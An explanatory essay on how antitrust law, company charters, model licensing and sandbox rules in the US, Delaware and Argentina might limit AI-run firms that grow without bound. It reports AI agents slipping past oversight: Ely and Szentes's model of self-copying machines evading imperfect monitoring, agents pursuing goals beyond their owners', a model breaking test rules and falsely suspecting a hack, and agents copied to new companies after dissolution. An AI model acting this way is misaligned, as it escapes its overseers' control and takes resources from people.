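# Antitrust, licensing and capital limits as checks on the growth of AI agents and AI-run firms

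## How could an AI agent or AI-run firm outgrow everyone else?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, such as buying, selling or signing contracts, with little human direction. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it. Some writers on AI risk fear that competition will favour agents whose goals have no upper limit, because these agents reinvest whatever they gain. They fear that such agents will end up holding most of the world's resources. Societies already restrain large businesses through licences, antitrust law (the law against monopolies and cartels), taxes, and rules on how much of their own money owners must put at risk. Whether any of these would restrain an AI agent depends on how it would grow.

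In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) illustrate what developers are aiming for with an instruction from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and must work out how to do it. They also warn that an owner cannot be sure what such an agent is optimizing, because training shapes its goals in ways that nobody can yet determine. An agent told to earn a modest profit may therefore pursue a more ambitious goal.

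### Who owns a firm and who runs it

A company is a legal person, which means it can hold property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. Shareholders own it, while directors and managers run it, and in a large company these are mostly different people. Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to cover the company's debts. If a company with $50,000 in the bank causes $1 million of damage, its victims can usually collect only the $50,000.

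An AI agent fits into this structure most easily as a manager, choosing the suppliers, prices and staff while humans keep the shares. Bills in Delaware and Argentina address how far the law should let an AI go beyond that role.

A firm's growth depends on who owns it as well as who runs it, because owners can take money out. A shop whose owner spends the profits on a house stays the same size however good its manager is. An AI-run firm can keep growing only if its owners leave the profits in or nobody can take them out.

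### The selection argument

Suppose many agents trade in the same economy. Some have bounded goals, such as covering the rent or filling an order, and once they meet those goals they stop or pass the surplus to their owners. Others have open-ended goals, such as making an account balance as large as possible, which more resources always serve better. These agents reinvest their gains in more stock, more computing power or more copies of themselves. If they keep growing faster than the others, they eventually hold most of the wealth, even if they were rare at the start and nobody intended the result. This process resembles natural selection, with wealth in place of offspring.

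Suppose an agent starts with 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grows 20% a year while everyone else's grows 2%. The ratio of its wealth to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.20/1.02, or about 1.176. The agent has as much wealth as everyone else combined when 1.176 to the power *t* equals 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.176, or about 28 years. Its share is only 5% after ten years and 21% after twenty, but 57% after thirty and 87% after forty.

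A smaller starting stake delays this less than one might expect. An agent that starts with 0.01% of all wealth, a hundredth of the original stake, still reaches half in 57 years. The growth rate matters more. If the original agent grows at 10% a year instead of 20%, it needs 61 years, and at 2% its share never grows.

This calculation depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes constant returns, so that the agent's billionth dollar earns as much as its first. It also assumes that markets never fill up, whereas a shop that has sold a soap dispenser to everyone nearby must find new customers or enter a trade it knows less well. It assumes that no rival copies the agent's method and no government intervenes. It leaves out bad luck, though a firm that reinvests everything has little in reserve when a large bet fails. And by the year the agent holds half of all wealth, total wealth in the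 example is growing at 11% a year, which is hard to reconcile with finite land, energy and customers.

Human-run firms offer a partial test of whether a firm can outgrow everyone else by reinvesting its profits. Their shareholders also tend to prefer more profit to less, and some companies have reinvested for generations, yet none has come near owning half of the world's wealth. Owners took dividends, heirs spent their inheritance, head offices lost track of distant branches, and governments intervened. Saturated markets and hostile governments would also slow an AI-run firm, but heirs would not, and the firm may have less trouble running many branches if it can copy its best manager for each one.

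Any check has to change one of the numbers in the calculation. It can cap the agent's wealth, as a legal ceiling on holdings would; lower its growth rate, roughly as taxes and capital requirements do; or bar entry, as charters and licences are meant to, so that the agent never gets its first 1%. A ceiling at 5% of all wealth would start to bind in about the tenth year of the example, and would then hold for as long as somebody enforced it against everything the agent controls. Slowing the agent's growth only delays its rise unless its growth rate falls to everyone else's. Barring entry takes little effort if done early, but does nothing about an agent already in business.

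### Machines that make machines

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, disputes the evolutionary version of the argument, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks put forward. Unlike nature, people can plan which AI systems to keep and copy. They can choose docile and obedient ones, so even a fiercely competitive market might not favour selfish machines. The paper accepts that there is a danger if AI systems come to reproduce without human supervision.

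Much then depends on whether buyers can tell what they are choosing. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this problem. Each firm is one machine, made up of hardware and the AI inside it. Humans decide how much electricity the machine gets, and the AI decides how to divide the output. It makes up to *h* copies of itself and turns the rest into goods for people. A machine must make one copy to replace itself, so *h* = 1 is the efficient setting. Then a software error produces a few machines with *h* slightly above 1.

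If buyers can read the code perfectly, they pay nothing for machines that over-copy. Firms then give those machines less electricity, and the faulty line stays negligible or dies out. If buyers cannot read the code at all, the faulty machines sell at the normal price, get the normal amount of electricity and multiply faster than the sound ones.

In the intermediate case, buyers see how many copies a machine made, but with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. Ely and Szentes assume, harshly for the faulty machines, that the market destroys all the copies whenever the reading falls outside the normal range. Even so, the faulty line grows each generation by a factor of at least *h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*), where *G* gives the probability that the random error keeps the reading inside that range. For *h* just above 1, the gain from extra copies is proportional to *h* − 1, while the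 risk of detection rises far more slowly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error is at most 0.1 either way, and that its likelihood is highest at zero and falls evenly to nothing at those limits. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then escapes detection 99.5% of the time, so its line grows by about half a percent per generation (1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005). More accurate monitoring makes the successful deviations smaller but never removes them. Ely and Szentes prove that, unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which the machines make nothing but machines and human consumption falls to zero. Hadfield and Koh present this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that ideal competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

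This theorem describes a very simple economy in which nobody inspects, licenses, sues or taxes. Buyers treat all readings in the normal range alike, even if a long run of readings near the top would make a real inspector suspicious. At half a percent per generation, a faulty line takes about 140 generations to double, and the model does not specify how long a generation lasts. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that the catastrophe will happen, but better evidence that buyers' caution may not be enough to prevent it without some outside rule.

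Ely and Szentes's model assumes constant returns to scale, which leaves the size of a firm undetermined, so they give each firm one machine. The takeover therefore happens in an economy where every firm is tiny, and an antitrust cap on the size of single firms would never bind.

### What AI-run firms do today

Real AI-run firms are nowhere near this. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, starting with a simulated vending machine. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) recounts that the test began as part of a set of evaluations for dangerous abilities, since an AI that earns its own money could spend it on ends its owners never approved. The models of late 2024 were bad at it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was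 the first to beat the human baseline. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year with an average of $15,514.70 in the bank.

An AI agent running a real vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had similar results. Customers talked the agent into giving them discounts and free tungsten cubes, and it made large losses. Anthropic then switched to newer models and added better tools, more oversight and a second agent as manager. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, these changes largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. By the end of 2025, the best models could run such a machine at a profit, according to technews.

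Running a shop is harder. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco under an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna $100,000. Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely, and they were right. An SFGate reporter who visited in September, quoted at length in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found that $60,000 of the money was left, there were no other customers in the shop, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

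Luna also relies heavily on people. Attendants restock the shelves and greet customers. Andon Labs, not Luna, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot also quotes a clerk who said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy that Luna itself had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

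Rent and wages explain part of the shop's losses, but a newer Andon Labs test involved neither. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, with results from December 2026, three leading models each started five online businesses of their own devising. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a browser, and ran for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money, from $18 at the best to $503 at a seller of funeral programmes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, puts the totals at 12 sales and a loss of $2,742, before the cost of computing. That is 18% of the starting capital, though new businesses often lose money at first and the figure is not a sound basis for projecting losses over a year.

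GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent little and so had the smallest average loss. It also requested human help 21 times, though the test allowed none. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but still lost $203 per business. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment with a starting point similar to the selection argument's, an open-ended goal. The agent was told to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It had a working phone app, $350 and unlimited computing for 24 hours. It gained five users, earned no new revenue and lost $447, which shows that an agent can be given an unlimited goal without having the ability to pursue it.

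The best growth figures come from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up whose network of agents runs three small online businesses that the company bought. According to company figures in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), monthly revenue has risen 127.7% at one business and is 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third is too new to judge. These figures are for revenue, not profit. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

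The agent in the worked example needs a 20% return every year for 28 years, whereas Luna's budget shrank by 40% in five months. Apart from the vending machines, none of these businesses has reported a profit that it could reinvest, and in each case people put up the money. This is only limited reassurance, because the vending machines went from giving away stock to turning a profit as the models improved. According to technews, Andon Labs expects its shop and its café in Stockholm, which also loses money, to become profitable too. In September 2026 the company began to open Pion, the platform on which it runs these businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list.

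## May an AI run a company, and who decides?

Andon Labs needed no new law to put Luna in charge of its shop, because the company remained the tenant and the employer, and Luna only managed the business for it. The law is less clear when an AI runs a company with no human owner, because there is normally someone who collects the profits and can close the company down. Scholars disagree about whether existing law allows a company without an owner. Lawmakers in several American states have tried to rule out legal rights for AI, while officials in Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws that would give AI-run firms a legal form of their own.

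### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and in later work that software can already control a company by itself. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners are called members. The members write an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions, and the law gives them great freedom over its terms.

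Suppose Ann forms an LLC and is its only member. She writes an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular AI agent decides, transfers the agent's software and some money to the company, and then resigns. The company still has its bank account, and its only instructions are to follow the agent. The agent now controls a legal person, though it is not one itself, and can use the company to own property, sign contracts and sue.

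Ann's resignation is the weak step because, under the uniform LLC act, a model law that many states have adopted in some version, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that Ann could have used the operating agreement to remove this rule before she left, since it is not among the rules the act says an agreement may not change. Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Ann might also try forming two LLCs and making each the only member of the other, so that each always has a member.

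No court has yet decided whether an AI system may fill a company's decision-making role, according to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and worried about the consequences. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controller would do best at first in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is a great advantage. Owning a company would also give the software an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth while its partners assumed they were dealing with people. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. American states mostly do not know who controls the companies they register, a company can move its registration elsewhere, and states compete for the fees.

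Much of this warning holds even if Bayern is wrong about companies without members. An owner who signed the forms for a fee and never looked at the accounts would restrain the agent no more than having no owner would.

### Bans on AI personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, so a chatbot cannot own a house or sue in its own name under them. These laws don't stop Ann's agent, because her LLC, which is already a legal person, owns the money and signs the contracts. They also don't cover the much more common case of a company whose human owner lets an agent make every decision.

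*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder hands the market research, prototype and investor pitch to unsupervised AI agents. Kolt calls these agents de facto subjects of law because they can comply with the law or break it whatever their legal status. Denying them personhood does not change what they do or how fast the company grows.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar an AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A firm could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever an AI recommends. An inspector would have to examine how the firm makes its decisions to detect this, because its records would list a human manager.

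### Delaware's draft

Delaware matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In July 2025 the governor signed a resolution telling the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents (BillSponsor, 2025, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*). A sandbox lets firms try something new under supervision, with some of the usual rules waived.

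The resulting draft of 2 June 2026, headed as the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking.

Only an organisation formed in Delaware could apply, so a person would have to set up an ordinary company first. The applicant would have to describe the business and its risks, list the state rules it wants waived, prove that it has enough money, and swear that it can shut the agent down. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would normally decide within 30 days. It could not waive a rule if the agency in charge of it objected, and criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full.

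Each AIC would have exactly one member, which could not be another AIC. A member that went bankrupt or dissolved would lose its membership, and an AIC without a member would have to wind up. The operating agreement could not change this. Ann's method would therefore fail for an AIC, though the draft would not change the rules for ordinary LLCs.

The member would have to contribute enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and add more whenever the company fell below it. In return, the member would get unusually strong protection from the company's debts. Courts sometimes make the owner of an ordinary company pay its debts because the company was merely the owner's instrument. The draft rules out liability on that basis alone, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The member would still be liable if it used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking,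 or let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, and the participant would have to keep the records for two years after the test. The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends what it does. This would make it harder for a company to escape a fraud claim by arguing that software cannot know or intend anything.

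Before dealing with anyone, the company would have to disclose its registration number, the date the test ends, where to complain, and the fact that Delaware does not endorse it. Read literally, the draft lets the company deal only with other organisations, because a test may involve only a "counterparty", and its definition excludes individuals. On that reading, a shop like Andon Market could not serve walk-in customers.

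Each test could last at most 24 months. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law, was about to do so, or had gone beyond the approved business. Harm to the interests of the state or its residents would also be enough. The participant could appeal to the committee but no further. The sandbox would close after 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after passage unless lawmakers extended it.

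The draft does not limit an AIC's assets, revenue or market share, and an AIC would pay the same $1,000 annual tax however large it became. The closest the draft comes to limiting growth is requiring a separate application for every innovation, so an agent could not move freely into a new trade as its first market filled up. The committee may also attach conditions when it approves an application, and could presumably use that power to cap assets.

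Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced the draft as a bill, and State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. Reports that it has cleared a subcommittee probably refer to the Sandbox Subcommittee, which is part of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), not the legislature.

Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies already faces opposition in Washington. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor on 26 October to request documents. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI.

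### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government sent its own bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, as part of a rewrite of its 1972 companies law. The law firm Marval describes two relevant forms of company in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. A company could do business entirely through AI agents, with no employees, if it put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a company version of the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that runs its funds and decisions through code on a blockchain.

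President Javier Milei presents the result as a "non-human corporation" that may have human shareholders but does not need them. But according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the DAO form requires a human legal representative for acts that need a person's signature, and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, the company must also have a human compliance officer.

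For a company that keeps growing, the lack of shareholders matters more than the human signatures, because without shareholders nobody is entitled to take the profits out. The promoter's liability concerns the company's first obligations, when it is small, and may be little help against a company that has been reinvesting its profits for twenty years.

Marval's summary of the Argentine bill lists no limit on size. The bill would also make a limit harder to add, because it bars registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict or condition what the law allows. Delaware's committee could include a size limit in an approval, whereas an Argentine registry would probably have to wait for Congress to act. As of early July 2026, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

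### Is recognition a good idea?

The best argument for these laws is that AI agents will do business anyway. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and push the activity offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A legal form would give victims somebody to sue and officials a trail to follow. Milei similarly argues that regulators would find a named company easier to deal with than software operating out of sight.

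Milei also argues that such firms could not exist without limited liability, because nobody can predict what an AI agent will do. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that Milei compares the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. It also reports that companies would have to disclose the people who ultimately own them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this comparison supports the other side. According to The Next Web, he pointed out that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. His main objection is that company law exists to keep a clearly accountable human behind a company's decisions, and that removing this person creates a gap in liability. Suleyman agreed, arguing that the law should give an AI agent no higher status than a laptop. Other critics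 add that the threat of prison, which restrains human executives, would have little effect on an algorithm.

Nay and Milei are right that a registered firm is easier to supervise than an unregistered one. But registration would be voluntary in Delaware, and an operator who wanted to avoid attention could keep using an ordinary LLC. The state therefore has to offer an incentive to register. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this would be the liability shield. If a company caused more harm than its capital could cover, the people it harmed would bear the rest of the loss. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and the case for it underdeveloped, according to TechSpot.

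The people making the case also have something to gain. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that of the two people who set out the plan, Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run it and Nay founded the firm building it. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to that revenue. This is the competition for fees that LoPucki warned about. It does not make the plan wrong, but it gives Delaware a reason to avoid a cap on growth, which would make its terms less attractive.

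### Licensing a firm or licensing a model

A company charter or sandbox permit applies to one business. Governments can also control the trained AI system, or model, which may power thousands of agents in different firms. A model licence allows a developer to release the model but does not directly limit how much those firms may own.

The United States moved towards licensing AI models in 2026 without openly adopting a licensing system. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's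 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes these events and treats them together as a licensing system in practice.

The order against Anthropic shows that a government can take a model off the market quickly. This would appeal to an official worried about AI-run firms, because withdrawing a model affects every business that depends on it, including those the official has never heard of. But a harmless shop would lose its AI manager along with the firm that caused the concern, and either could switch to another developer's model or one that anyone can download and run.

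A model licence is also a poor test of who will accumulate wealth. An agent can earn a few percentage points more than its rivals every year even if its model doesn't look dangerous before release. Reviewers would have to predict how thousands of separate businesses might use the model, but the wealth they want to limit would appear only later, in those businesses' accounts.

### What happens when the licence ends

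Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that AI-run corporations already have an off-switch, because governments create corporations and can dissolve them by withdrawing their charters. This power is well established for companies run by people, and it still applies when an AI runs the company.

Dissolution removes the company's right to sign new contracts and carry on business in its own name. An agent that needs suppliers, tenants' rights or a bank account would find trade much harder without a company. A licence with an end date has a further advantage over an indefinite charter, because the firm must apply to renew it, and officials can then consider how large the firm has become without having to prove wrongdoing.

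But dissolving a company does not shut down the AI agent that worked for it. Unlike an employee, who would have to find another job, the agent can be copied to a new company with everything it has learned. This is why it matters that Delaware's applicants must be able to terminate the agent as well as close the business. The draft does not require anyone to delete the model behind the agent, which may belong to a developer with many other customers.

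Dissolution does not take away the money either, because under the Delaware draft an AIC that winds up pays its creditors and gives whatever is left to its member. The member can also withdraw profits earlier, provided enough capital remains, or close the company at any time. These powers would help an owner whose agent was growing the business against the owner's wishes, but they do not limit growth that the owner and the agent both want.

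The agent in the earlier worked example, which starts with 1% of all wealth, would hold about 1.4% after a 24-month test. If its AIC then closed and the member put all the proceeds into a new company run by a copy of the same agent, growth would continue from 1.4%. A licensing body could refuse the second application, but only if the new company needed a licence and officials could tell who or what was behind it.

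## Does antitrust law stop a firm that grows without buying rivals?

Neither Delaware's draft nor Argentina's bill limits how large an AI-run company may become. Antitrust law applies to a company whether a person or an AI manages it, and American courts have used it to break up companies such as Standard Oil. But it mainly restricts how firms treat their competitors and which companies they buy. The agent in the worked example relies on organic growth, meaning growth from a firm's own sales and reinvested profit, so it doesn't need unfair tactics or acquisitions.

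### What counts as monopolising

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of American trade. In *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court divided the offence into two elements. First, the firm must have monopoly power, which is a high degree of market power (the ability to hold prices above the competitive level in a particular market). Second, it must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

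Grinnell was an easy case, so the Court did not have to decide how far a firm may go in growing by itself. The alarm companies that Grinnell controlled had 87% of the national market for monitored burglar and fire alarms that insurers accredited. One of them, ADT, had bought 27 alarm businesses. The companies had also divided territories by contract since 1906, cut prices where they faced competition, and threatened to retaliate against firms that considered entering the market.

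An appeals court had already faced that question in a case against Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminium. Its decision was final because the Supreme Court lacked enough qualified justices to hear the case. Hand (1945) recounted in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* that Alcoa's output rose from less than 42 million pounds at two plants in 1912 to about 327 million at five plants in 1934. That is average growth of almost 10% a year.

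Judge Hand was willing to assume that Alcoa had competed honestly since 1912, but he still ruled against it. He reasoned that nothing had forced the company to keep doubling its capacity before others could enter. He saw "no more effective exclusion" than taking each new opportunity as it opened and meeting every newcomer with new capacity and an experienced organisation. An AI agent with an open-ended goal would behave much like this.

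Hand made an exception for a firm that has a monopoly "thrust upon it", or that outlasts its rivals through skill, because the successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". Alcoa's persistent expansion put it outside that exception. The court also found that Alcoa had imposed an unlawful price squeeze on makers of aluminium sheet, so the case did not depend on expansion alone. In a price squeeze, a supplier charges its customers so much for a material, and so little for its own finished product, that they cannot compete. The S.D.N.Y. noted this finding in a later ruling on remedies, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950).

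The law has since moved far from Hand's position. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a New York law firm complained that Verizon, the local telephone monopolist, filled rivals' orders late to discourage customers from leaving. The Court dismissed the claim. It held that a firm may lawfully have monopoly power and charge monopoly prices unless it also engages in anticompetitive conduct. It reasoned that the chance to charge such prices, "at least for a short period", attracts talent and rewards risk. The justices also worried that wrongly condemning hard competition would discourage the behaviour the law exists to protect.

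The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* in the same case agreed, calling it well established that Section 2 does not prohibit being a monopoly.

Trinko was about refusing to help rivals, not about building factories, and it did not overrule Alcoa. But a court that followed it would struggle to condemn a firm merely for expanding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had taken a similar view in 1980, when it dismissed a complaint against the chemical company DuPont. DuPont had set out to capture most of the growth in demand for a white pigment by building new capacity, and the FTC accepted this because DuPont's process was cheaper than its rivals'.

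Antitrust law protects low prices in a similar way. According to Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026), a price cut is unlawful only if the price is below cost and the firm is dangerously likely to recoup its losses later. Suppose a human-run shop pays $10 to stock and sell an item, while an AI-run shop with no managers' salaries pays $7. The AI-run shop can lawfully charge $8 until the other closes, because $8 is above its own cost.

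### What the Google ruling leaves lawful

Section 2 still applies to an agent that protects its lead by keeping rivals away from customers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements that accompany search results by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. Google paid more than $26 billion for these arrangements in 2021. The government did not argue that Google had won its lead unlawfully, and Mehta said Google had the best search engine in the industry.

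Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

If the ruling stands, an AI-run firm will have to avoid contracts of this kind, but it could still reach a 90% share by offering a better product. It would also keep most of its earnings. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports state enforcers' complaint that Google remains free to buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". For a firm that grows by reinvesting, accumulated profits matter more than any one contract.

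### Dominance in Europe

European Union law also allows a firm to become dominant. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits only the abuse of a dominant position. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Post Danmark* (2012) that the article is not meant to stop a firm from becoming dominant on its merits. The court presumes dominance at a market share of 50% and has sometimes found it at less. A dominant firm has a special responsibility not to damage the remaining competition.

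In Europe, unlike in the United States, a dominant firm can break the law just by charging unfairly high prices. But Agranat and Gal (2025) note in *Fueling Concentration* that even jurisdictions with such a rule apply it only in extreme cases. European law is more lenient towards firms that are still growing, because Article 102 applies only once a firm is dominant, whereas American law also covers attempts to monopolise. An agent with 20% of a market could not breach Article 102, though the EU's separate rules on agreements between firms might still apply to an exclusive contract. The Digital Markets Act adds duties for a few very large online platforms.

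### Growth without a merger

Merger control, the legal review of company purchases before or after they happen, is much stricter than the rules on growth without acquisitions. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a company from acquiring another's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", a test the U.S. Supreme Court applied to a merger of two brewers in 1966. The government does not have to wait for a monopoly or prove bad conduct.

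That year the U.S. Supreme Court also stopped a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains, Von's and Shopping Bag, which together had 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. The Court said that Congress had strengthened the law in 1950 to prevent economic concentration by keeping many small competitors in business. Courts today would almost certainly allow the merger. But even in 1966, Von's could have lawfully reached 7.5% by opening more stores.

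There are good reasons to treat mergers differently from internal growth. A merger removes a competitor, while a new shop usually gives customers more choice. A merger also happens on a particular date, so officials can review and block it, whereas a firm that grows by 20% a year without buying rivals has no single event that needs their approval.

This matters less for human-run firms, because they often need to buy other companies to grow quickly. An acquisition brings trained staff, working branches and managers who know the trade. An AI-run firm can instead copy an agent that already knows the trade and rent more computing power to run it. Renting from a cloud provider is an ordinary purchase from a supplier, and copying its own software involves no other company.

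Regulators can somewhat broaden what counts as a merger. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had entered a merger when it hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology, although the authority then cleared the deal. That reasoning still applies only when one firm acquires another's business. Merger control would also matter more if an AI-run firm needed mines, warehouses or power stations that other companies already owned. Skyfall AI bought the three online businesses that its agents run, but deals that small normally escape review.

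### Large firms with small market shares

A firm has monopoly power only in relation to a market, so the outcome of a case often depends on how the court defines that market. DuPont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but in 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it had no monopoly because buyers could switch to other flexible wrapping, of which cellophane was less than 20%. Alcoa's share of the aluminum ingot market was 33%, 64% or more than 90%, depending on whether the court counted recycled metal and the ingots that Alcoa used itself. Judge Learned Hand considered 90% enough for a monopoly, doubted whether 60% or 64% was enough, and considered 33% too little.

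The same issue decided *FTC v. Meta*. The FTC accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of monopolising "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors and dismissed the case in November 2025, after a trial, because the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. In October 2026 the FTC was urging an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). A company can therefore buy two large rivals and still win if its market has changed by the time of the trial.

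This test does not depend on a firm's total size. Grinnell's group was a monopolist in 1961 with about $57 million of revenue, because accredited alarm companies took in only $65 million in total. A firm with 10% of every market in the country would be thousands of times larger but would not be a monopolist in any of them.

Suppose the agent in the worked example spread its business so evenly that its share of every market equalled its share of all wealth. Its share would pass 33% in about year 24, 64% in year 32 and 90% in year 42. American courts now often accept a share of about 70% as evidence of monopoly power, and the agent would reach that in year 34. The EU's presumption of dominance would apply from year 28, but the agent could keep growing as long as it did not abuse its position.

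Moving from one market into the next would not break the law either. In a footnote to Trinko, the U.S. Supreme Court held that using power in one market to enter another is unlawful only if the firm behaves anticompetitively and is dangerously likely to monopolise the second market. An agent that sought only a tenth of each market would be nowhere near monopolising any of them.

This test is narrower than the history of the Sherman Act might suggest. Hand noted that Congress in 1890 had also wanted to end "great aggregations of capital" because individuals were helpless before them. Some scholars now want enforcers to look beyond single markets again. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that Meta has more power from controlling an ecosystem of linked markets than it would from dominating one platform. But the companies they discuss, including Google, Apple and Amazon,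 dominate several of their markets, so the argument is less useful against a firm that dominates none.

### Do AI agents gain power as more people use them?

Agranat and Gal describe how a shopping agent that buys for many people could become powerful without owning much. Suppose a quarter of a retailer's customers shop through the same agent. The agent asks for a discount, and the retailer agrees because it would lose too many sales by refusing. The agent's users then pay less than other shoppers, so more people sign up, and the agent can demand a larger discount. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Agranat and Gal expect a few agents to eventually drive out the others, even if those have better technology.

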